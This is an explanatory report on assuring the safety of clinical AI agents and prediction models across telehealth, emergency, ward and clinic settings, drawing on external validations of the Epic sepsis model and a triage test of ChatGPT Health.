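# Clinical AI agents across inpatient, outpatient, telehealth and emergency care: how safety assurance changes when one system serves them all

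## Four care settings, agent frameworks and the meaning of safety assurance

A clinical AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as the health record, and takes or recommends actions in patient care. Older risk scores only calculate a number from the data they are given. Hospitals and companies that make health-record software now build agents on common platforms, so one health system can run the same software on its wards, in its clinics, on its telephone lines and in its emergency department.

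In October 2025, Angus, Khera and colleagues published *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA. They concluded that the effects of a health AI tool depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. If they are right, a hospital that has shown an agent to be safe in one setting has only part of the evidence it needs to use it in another. How much more evidence it needs depends on how the two settings differ and on what the hospital changes when it moves the agent.

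### How the settings differ

Inpatients have a bed on a hospital ward. Outpatients come to a clinic for an appointment and go home. Telehealth is care by telephone, video or message. The emergency department takes whoever arrives, at any hour, and sees the most urgent cases first.

| | Telehealth | Emergency department | Inpatient ward | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sick patients are | Mostly minor problems, with a few emergencies among them | Anything from a sprain to a cardiac arrest | Sick enough to need a bed; some get worse | Mostly stable, often with long-term illness |
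| What staff know when they decide | What the patient reports, plus the record if the service has access | Little at first; test results arrive over hours | Days of notes, tests and observation | A long record, with gaps since the last visit |
| How soon an error shows | Hours to days, often at another provider | Minutes to hours | Hours to a few days | Weeks to months |
| Who can examine the patient | Nobody | Nurses and doctors, all short of time | Staff on hand day and night | A clinician during the visit, nobody between visits |
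| Which actions are possible | Advise, prescribe some drugs, send an ambulance | Resuscitate, inject fast-acting drugs, scan, admit, send home | Adjust treatment, monitor, repeat tests | Prescribe, refer, order tests, book a return visit |

These are typical cases, and the settings overlap. When the wards are full, an emergency department ends up caring for admitted patients in its corridor with its own staffing. Telehealth includes a first call at midnight from a patient the clinician has never met, as well as a booked video review with a doctor who has known the patient for ten years.

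How long an error takes to show affects both the chance of noticing it and the chance of correcting it. Emergency department staff often find out quickly, but the patient may already have received the drug. Clinic staff have plenty of time to correct a mistake but little to prompt them to do so. A telehealth service may never learn of its error, because a caller it wrongly told to rest at home may go to a different hospital. A lack of complaints is therefore weaker evidence of safety in telehealth than on a ward.

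### One omission at four stops

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. She takes a blood thinner, apixaban, twice a day to prevent clots. Her cardiologist works for another organisation, so the drug appears in a scanned letter but not on her medication list. One evening she has chest pain and rings a telehealth line. At each stage of her care from then on, an AI agent prepares the summary that the clinician reads, and every summary leaves out the apixaban.

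On the telephone, the omission does little harm if the rest of the call goes well. A 71-year-old with chest pain needs an ambulance whether or not she takes a blood thinner. The nurse may tell her to chew an aspirin, the usual advice for a suspected heart attack, and that adds some risk of bleeding. Undertriage, or giving a patient a lower level of urgency than the condition needs, would be a far worse mistake at this stage. The omission is also easy to correct here, because the patient is awake and can read her pill box labels aloud if somebody asks.

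In the emergency department, the same gap is dangerous. The team suspects a heart attack and decides to give heparin, a fast-acting blood thinner. A full dose on top of that day's apixaban can cause serious bleeding. If the hospital cannot open the blocked artery with a catheter in time, the team may consider a clot-dissolving drug instead, which could cause bleeding into the brain. The team makes these decisions within minutes, and routine clotting tests may not reveal the error because they can look normal in someone who takes apixaban.

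If she gets through that night unharmed and moves to a ward, the omission creates the opposite risk. Apixaban isn't on her drug chart, so nobody gives it, and its protection wears off within a day or two. The added risk of a stroke on any one day is small, and there are more chances to catch the mistake here than at any other stop. The pharmacist who compares the chart with her earlier prescriptions could notice it, as could a nurse, her daughter or the patient herself.

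When she goes home, she follows the discharge letter, which copies the ward's list, and stops taking her apixaban. Six weeks later, the clinic doctor has no reason to doubt her medication list because it matches the letter. Without treatment, a few in every hundred patients like her have a stroke each year. Most probably nothing happens for months, and a stroke may be the first sign of the error.

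The software made the same mistake at all four stops, equally often and for the same reason. The harm was bleeding at one stop and clotting at another, and the time for correction ranged from minutes to months. A hospital that measured only how often the summaries omit a drug would get the same number for every stop, and could not tell from it whether the risk was acceptable at any of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review covering systems from predictive models to agents, argues that checking the final answer is insufficient because an early retrieval error can spread through everything an agent does afterwards. It proposes testing whether the agent fails "detectably and recoverably" when information is missing or wrong. The same software passes that test on the ward but fails it in the clinic.

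### Agents and modular frameworks

Researchers draw the boundary of the word "agent" in slightly different places. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties:

- it works in several steps, with the result of one step shaping the next;
- it calls on outside tools or databases as it needs them;
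- it keeps track of the task from step to step;
- it coordinates several roles or modules, each with its own responsibility.

They excluded static prediction and single-turn question answering. Answering a medical question does not make a general chatbot an agent. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, likewise judged systems by what they do rather than what their makers call them. This is a sensible precaution because vendors now call many products agents.

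A modular agent framework is a system made of separate agents or functions that its owner can add, remove or reconfigure. An orchestrator decides which module handles each task and passes information between modules. In the telehealth call above, the orchestrator might send the caller's identity to a record module, which fetches her medical history and medication list. It might send her description of the pain to a triage module, which proposes a level of urgency. It would then combine the results for the nurse and hand the conversation to a third module that drafts the note. In the emergency department, the hospital would keep the record module but replace the module that questions callers with one that reads monitors and laboratory results.

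Frameworks are attractive because different care settings can reuse the same modules. Repairing the record module so that it reads scanned letters fixes it in every setting at once, but until then every setting has the fault. Four clinicians who see matching medication lists may take the agreement as confirmation, when the same module has misread the same record four times. Replacing one module also changes the input to the others. For example, a triage module trained on fluent descriptions of pain may now receive a nurse's abbreviations. Testing each module separately does not show whether they work together.

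### What health systems run in 2026

Surveys mostly count AI use in general rather than agents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed responses from 2,203 US hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. It found that 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. About a third had a chatbot for patients. The survey did not count agents separately. The nearest figures for agents come from a vendor. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* cites its research, published in January 2026, in which 43% of US health executives were piloting or testing agents and 3% had put them into live workflows. The 3% predates the deployments described below and is probably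 too low by now.

Epic has the most prominent platform. In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, 53% of hospitals used its record software. Epic sells three ready-made agents, Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. In March 2026 it announced Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop tool that lets hospitals build their own agents inside Epic's existing guardrails (MedCity News, 2026). Early adopters were using it by August, and wide release is due in 2027 (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). A hospital can switch on one of about 120 AI features as supplied, adapt it, or make an agent and share it with others.

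At Advocate Health, an early adopter, one agent reads a patient's history, medications and progress notes and writes a short summary for the hospital pharmacist who verifies drug orders. Other agents there prepare charts for infusion treatment, handle parts of the scheduling and message patients beforehand. ECU Health in North Carolina, another early adopter, uses one agent to summarise records for the nurses who arrange transfers between hospitals and another to summarise them for discharge rounds. These details come from HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). The discharge agent runs in all nine ECU hospitals, according to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026). ECU reports saving about 20 hours of chart review a week, which Epic attributes to the discharge agent but HLTH and Fierce Healthcare attribute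 to the transfer agent.

Health systems are also using other vendors' products across care settings. AtlantiCare was the first customer to use Oracle's Clinical AI Agent in clinics and later one of the earliest to use it on wards and in nursing, according to *AtlantiCare cuts documentation time by 50% with Oracle AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. HIT Consultant reported that MUSC Health in South Carolina has a telephone agent that takes requests for repeat prescriptions and routes callers to clinical teams.

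Most of this is summarising and clerical work, and a member of staff usually reads the result before anything happens to a patient. Some of it may not meet the definition that Xu and colleagues use, since a tool that reads a chart and writes a paragraph is close to the plain text generation they exclude. That is little reassurance, because the tool that failed the invented patient was also only a summariser. The range of actions is also widening. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's agents can now perform tasks in other companies' software, and *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported the same week on plans for agents in ordinary appointments.

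Some in the industry want to go more slowly. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding back 50 of Epic's AI features to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Adam Farren, who runs Canvas Medical, a health record company that competes with Epic, told MedCity News that hospitals should begin with narrow agents because more can go wrong in a complex workflow. Farren has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point about complexity still holds.

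### What safety assurance consists of

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable for a stated use and setting. Its central document is the safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence in writing. Developers and hospitals may also keep a hazard log, a running list of the ways the system could contribute to harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how a safety case works and how it can fail. A hospital claims that its record module is acceptably safe on the wards. It tested the module on past charts and found that the summary omitted a blood thinner for 1 in every 200 patients who took one. As a control, a pharmacist checks each new patient's drugs within 24 hours and catches nine in ten omissions. About 1 in 2,000 of these patients therefore goes without the right drug for longer than a day, which the hospital judges acceptable. Then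 it switches the module on in the emergency department. The module may well omit blood thinners at the same rate there, but doctors decide whether to give heparin within minutes, and the pharmacist doesn't check until the morning. The rate of omissions that nobody catches in time would then be ten times higher, even though the software hasn't changed.

Central verification means designing safety checks once and applying them to every module or site that uses the system. A framework's developer might require every module to confirm the patient's identity before opening a record, or bar every module from placing a drug order without a clinician's signature. These checks suit hazards that are the same in every setting, such as mixing up two patients, but are poorly suited to hazards whose seriousness depends on who is with the patient.

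Local customisation, meaning the changes a site makes to thresholds, prompts, guidelines, permissions or workflow, is very common. In the survey, 51% of hospitals that used AI said they had developed some of it themselves, and Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means modifying commercial models, for instance by rewriting prompts. ECU Health adjusted its discharge agent's prompt right after launch, when staff complained that the summaries were too long, and HLTH reported that user satisfaction then rose substantially. But a shorter summary has to leave something out, so a separate test is needed to check whether the new prompt omits a blood thinner more often than the old one.

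Hospitals do test AI models locally, but unevenly. ASTP (2025), the US government's health IT office, found that most hospitals with predictive AI had checked models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to ask whether a product suits their own patients and workflows, then compare its live performance with the vendor's figures.

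Transfer evidence is evidence that a system safe in one setting or site is also safe in another. The easiest way to gather it is to run the system on old records from the new setting. A stronger test is silent mode, in which the system runs on live data there but staff and patients do not see its output. This exposes missing data and odd inputs, but it cannot show how a hurried doctor will respond to the advice. Testing that requires staff to use the system, at first under close supervision and ideally in a trial that compares patients treated with and without it. Few studies provide this kind of evidence. Fan and colleagues mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found mostly public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert panels. Many agents therefore first need evidence that safety in the laboratory carries over to patient care in any setting.

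### Two calculations

The first calculation concerns alarms. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition who trigger an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without it who do not. Bedside staff care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common the condition is.

Take an alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and a setting where 10% of patients have the condition. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have it and the alarm sounds for 80 of them. It also sounds for 10% of the other 900, which makes 90 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Now move the alarm to a setting where 1% have the condition. It sounds for 8 of the 10 who have it and for 99 of the 990 who do not, so 8 alarms in 107 are correct, about 7.5%. With *p* for the share of patients who have the condition, the general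 formula is

$$PPV = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

A nurse answers about two alarms for each real case in the first setting and more than thirteen in the second. For 47% of alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, the second setting would need a specificity of about 99.1%. A site can increase specificity by raising the alarm's threshold, but the alarm will then miss more real cases.

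The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move and that each patient counts once. Either assumption can be wrong. Early or mild illness is harder to detect than advanced illness, so sensitivity can fall too, and an alarm that recalculates every few minutes has many chances to be wrong about each patient. All of these problems arise with the Epic sepsis alarm, which hospitals use in both emergency departments and wards.

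The second calculation is for the happy case in which nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose a hospital has used an agent in *n* cases and seen no harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%; with any higher rate, so clean a run would be rarer still. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

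$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred harmless cases are compatible with a harm rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. The hospital needs 30,000 harmless cases to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they share one underlying rate, and that somebody would have noticed any harm. Cases in test sets are often not independent. If 1,000 simulated conversations are really 50 scripts run 20 times each, and the agent does much the same on every run, then *n* is closer to 50 and the bound is about 6%. In telehealth, the weakest assumption is that somebody would have noticed harm, for the reason given earlier. HLTH reports that ECU's transfer agent has produced no hallucinations (invented content) since its launch, but neither HLTH nor Epic gives the number of summaries,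 so the bound can't be calculated. A check for invented content would also miss omissions, such as a blood thinner left out of a summary.

Moving a system between care settings breaks the assumption that it has a single rate of harm. If a system has been used 3,000 times without harm, 2,900 of them in clinics and 100 in the emergency department, the pooled data give an upper bound of 0.1% on that rate. For the emergency department alone, the bound is 3%. The clinic cases lower it only if someone can show that the two settings are alike in the ways that affect the risk of harm.

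## The Epic sepsis alarm in emergency departments and on wards

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a clinical model built centrally by one company and used in emergency departments and on wards at hundreds of hospitals. It is a prediction model, not an agent, that calculates a score from the health record and triggers an alert when the score is high enough. Researchers outside the company have tested it at many hospitals, and their results show what can go wrong when a hospital relies on evidence from elsewhere.

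Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses. Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the revised version and more than 100 organisations still had the first, according to company figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

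### How a record becomes an alert

The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. The first version is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and it uses the same weights at every hospital. Epic derived them from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The revised version combines many decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own records. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments, procedures and the drugs a patient has received. The score ranks patients but isn't a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

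Each hospital chooses the threshold, the score at which staff see an alert. For the first version, Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and an operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). For the revised version, Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for local tests. The hospital runs the model on its own patients and works out, for each possible threshold, how many sepsis cases the alarm would catch and how many patients staff would have to assess for each case caught. The right threshold depends on who receives the alert and what else they have to do. In 2021 Epic said that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

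### The Michigan test of 2021

The first large independent test came three years after the release. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%).

The Michigan researchers measured discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

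At the threshold of 6, the model generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, or about one real case in every eight alerts. All but 183 of the 843 patients it caught had already received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

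Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures may come from how sepsis was defined. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute, IHPI). The definition can change the result a good deal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from the revised version with three standard definitions and reported AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

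The first version also did badly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023, again with a threshold of 6. Within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value 7.6%. Counting alerts at any time in the hospital stay raised these to about 42% and 31%. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis began. The definition and time window differ from Michigan's, so these figures can't show whether the alarm was better or worse in an emergency department than on a ward.

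### Learning from clinicians' orders

Suppose that at 2 p.m. a nurse thinks a patient looks unwell. The doctor agrees and at 2.15 orders blood cultures and a lactate test, which are standard tests for suspected sepsis. At 2.40 the patient gets antibiotics. All of this enters the record, and at 2.45 the sepsis score crosses the threshold. At 5 p.m. new results show that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal definition of sepsis. A study that compares the alert with the formal onset counts this as a success with more than two hours' warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis half an hour before the alert.

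A model trained on records like this one correctly learns that the orders predict sepsis. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning that the model gets the right answer from a clue that will be missing when people most need its help. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, using the first version of Epic's model. They scored it three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions, until they kept only those from before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

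| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In about 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. In the period when an alarm could have given clinicians new information, its ranking of patients was no better than chance.

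The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 has at least two causes, since early predictions also have less data. To separate them, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which roughly suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss would have happened without any shortcut. That split is uncertain, however. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients and moments enter the calculation, so the difference between two scores doesn't measure how much a model's performance depends on clinical judgement.

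Epic disputed how far the finding applied. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with other workflows and had published on its benefits to patients. This may well be true, and it fits the view that the model's value depends on the hospital that uses it.

The usual checks for errors in training data do not catch this problem. Data leakage means a model was tested with information it could not have had in practice, such as a discharge code written days later. The lactate order is different because it is in the record when the model reads it. Yang and colleagues argue that a system can pass every timestamp check and still depend on someone having already become worried.

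This means the model's accuracy depends on local habits. If doctors at one hospital order lactate only when they suspect sepsis, the order is a strong clue. If another hospital's protocol requires the test for everyone with a fever, the order carries little information, and a model with weights from the first hospital will give too many patients high scores. On a short-staffed ward, the score may instead stay low while a patient gets worse, because nobody has noticed and ordered anything.

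A similar difference can arise within one hospital. Emergency department staff routinely take blood from many patients soon after arrival, while an unplanned lactate test at 3 a.m. on a ward usually means that someone is worried. A model that treats the two orders alike will be wrong about one of them. Other records can hold similar clues. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that had only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, performed nearly as well as models with the full health record.

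### The revised version, with local training

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the revised version before deciding whether to use it. Epic supplied the model's structure, list of inputs and training settings. The health system matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. It then ran the model in silent mode at nine hospitals from March to August 2024, and Dutta and colleagues analysed 198,494 encounters from that period.

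Dutta and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of care settings. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The hospitals, the training and the definition of sepsis were the same throughout, so the gap reflects differences between the settings and their patients. They attribute it to the mix of patients. Emergency departments treat both sprained ankles and organ failure, which are easy to tell apart. Ward patients are all fairly ill, and many have abnormal readings for reasons other than sepsis.

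The mix of patients also makes the overall result look better. The AUROC was 0.89 for whole hospital visits, but only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department later admitted. Two thirds of patients went home from the emergency department, and just 0.3% of those had sepsis. Giving them low scores raises the overall AUROC, but doctors rarely need software to identify these patients as low risk.

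The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms also changed, from a score of 9 across all patients to 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. The threshold of 9 caught 82% of all sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the threshold of 18 caught 69% of cases, and 19.5% of those it flagged had sepsis. More than a third of all patients admitted this way still reached 18. A hospital that set one threshold from the pooled data would therefore send far too many alerts to the staff caring for them.

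The alarm belongs outside the emergency department too, even though it ranks patients less well there. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), a study of a different sepsis model, found that 46% of one hospital's sepsis activations began outside the emergency department. About 10% of the emergency patients died, compared with 13.5% on general wards and nearly 25% in intensive care.

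Wong and colleagues tested the revised version at four health systems, in 227,091 encounters. All four had trained it on their own patients and were using its alerts in practice. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals studied | One academic referral centre | One academic referral centre | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
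| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The table also shows the limits of the previous section's base-rate calculation, which held specificity constant. Sepsis was more common at Michigan than at Emory, so that calculation would predict that a larger share of Michigan's alarms were correct. The share was only about half of Emory's, because specificity was 83% at Michigan and 94% at Emory.

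The model ranked patients better at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, which agrees with the Massachusetts result. This evidence is weaker than that result because the four systems differ in many other ways and Wong and colleagues did not separate emergency patients from ward patients. An earlier study of the first version at nine linked hospitals found a similar pattern, with worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (Michigan Medicine, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

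In the first hour of an emergency department visit, the revised version is unreliable until a blood count is available, and Epic advises customers to disregard its scores until then. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The accuracy figures exclude these patients, but a hospital's risk assessment has to include them. Their number depends partly on how fast the laboratory works.

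The revised version seems to depend less on clinicians' orders. When Wong and colleagues kept only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, and the alerts that correctly identified sepsis came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut off predictions at the order for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate order. The mix of patients probably changed with the cut-off, so this fall doesn't prove that the model relies on lactate orders. It is still large enough that a hospital should repeat the test on its own data.

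Even a correct warning may come too late to change anything. In Massachusetts, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the formal onset of sepsis. In the survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7 hours before formal onset. Sepsis is easier to recognize in a written case than on a busy shift, so the survey probably overstates how early clinicians act.

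### What local training adds

Neither study ran the untrained version alongside the locally trained one, so the benefit of local training is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from Tufts Medicine, whose three hospitals ran the standard version silently in 2024 without training it on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 per hospitalisation there. This is within the range for the four health systems that had trained it locally, so the benefit may be modest on this measure.

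They also showed how much the results depend on the measure used. A study that counts each patient once usually takes the patient's highest score, which ignores repeated false alarms. When they judged the model hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when they counted patients. Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 when they judged individual predictions, but they pooled all hours, so local training may not explain the whole difference.

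Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to spare staff. In a simulation, Tuttle and colleagues muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which then muted the later, correct alert. Because muting can remove most of an alarm's value, a hospital should test the mute setting as carefully as the alert threshold.

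None of these studies shows that patients do better with the alert. The most favourable result that Dutta and colleagues cite comes from a before-and-after study, in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert saved no one.

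### Two models that changed hospitals

Two other transfer studies had very different results. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, tested models that learn general patterns from millions of coded diagnoses, drugs and test results before training for a particular task. Their benchmark, FoMoH, has 14 tasks, such as predicting a stroke or a return to hospital. In the transfer experiment, they ran a model trained on Stanford's records on Columbia's records and fitted only a small final layer with local examples. It consistently did worse than the same type of model trained at Columbia from the start, and worse than simpler models built for each task.

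Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*. Their system finds self-harm visits in the short notes that emergency staff write when a patient arrives. A language model picks out possible cases and then extracts the evidence, such as the method of injury. A logistic regression trained at the Royal Melbourne Hospital makes the final decision. They measured accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than the AUROC and again has a maximum of 1. It was 0.887 at the Royal Melbourne, 0.884 at a regional hospital and 0.816 at Sunshine Hospital in the city's western suburbs, without retraining at the two new sites.

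The lower figure at Sunshine is probably mostly due to notes that were harder to classify, rather than a failure to transfer. When Chen and colleagues trained the final step on Sunshine's own notes, the score rose only to 0.824. Local training did change the balance of errors. With the Melbourne training, the system found 85% of cases and 71% of its alarms were correct; with local training, it found 77% and 80% were correct. Across the 2,576 self-harm visits in the Sunshine test, the Melbourne training found about 190 more cases and produced about 410 more false alarms. A hospital that wanted a different balance could adjust the threshold without changing the rest of the system.

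The contrast most likely comes from the different data each model uses. Columbia's records held an average of 118 distinct events per patient per year and Stanford's held 29, which Jeanselme and colleagues attribute to differences in both patients and recording habits. A number of events that is high for Stanford may therefore be ordinary at Columbia. A note that a patient took an overdose means the same thing at any hospital, and the language model had been trained on such sentences before it was given data from any of the three hospitals. The Australian task was also easier because the note usually states what happened, while the Columbia tasks required predictions about the future.

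Other differences make a firm conclusion impossible. The Australian hospitals are all in one state, and the American ones are on opposite coasts. The Columbia experiment moved a single model to a single new site. A firm conclusion would require building a text model and a coded-record model for the same task and moving both between the same hospitals.

The self-harm detector also depends on clinicians' judgement, since it works from what a nurse has already noticed and written down. That is not a problem when counting cases for public health, which is its purpose, but it would make the detector of little use as an early warning. Chen and colleagues tested it only in three emergency departments. A ward note may mention an overdose from years ago as part of the patient's history, and their results don't show how often the detector would mistake that for a new one.

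## General language models tested on triage and on ward diagnosis

A health system may use the same general language model to advise callers, sort emergency patients and suggest diagnoses on a ward, whereas the sepsis alarm does one job in several places. Researchers have tested such models on all three tasks, mostly with a single written prompt and no access to tools, so these tests evaluate the model without the rest of the agent. A hospital would need to run such a test only once if a good result in one setting predicted safety in another.

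### Advice to people at home

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for the public's health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a group led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine, reports the results. At the time, the product ran on a reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

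They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results. They presented each of these 60 vignettes, or short written cases, in 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle to care or a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. Three doctors had set the right answer beforehand on a four-level scale. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, with these results:

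| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | not possible | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | not possible |

Overtriage means assigning more urgency than the condition needs. Here it mostly meant an unnecessary routine appointment, and ChatGPT Health did not recommend an emergency department visit for any patient who could have stayed at home. In all 33 undertriaged emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

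The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin, in 5 of 32. The asthma patient was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly high, which is a bad sign because fast breathing during an asthma attack usually lowers it. ChatGPT Health correctly described the high level as an early sign that his breathing was failing, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

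Ramaswamy and colleagues added nine scenarios during peer review, five on suicidal thoughts and four on textbook emergencies, which is why their supplement lists 39. ChatGPT Health sent the patients with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness will develop. Pooling these four conditions with the original two lowers the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

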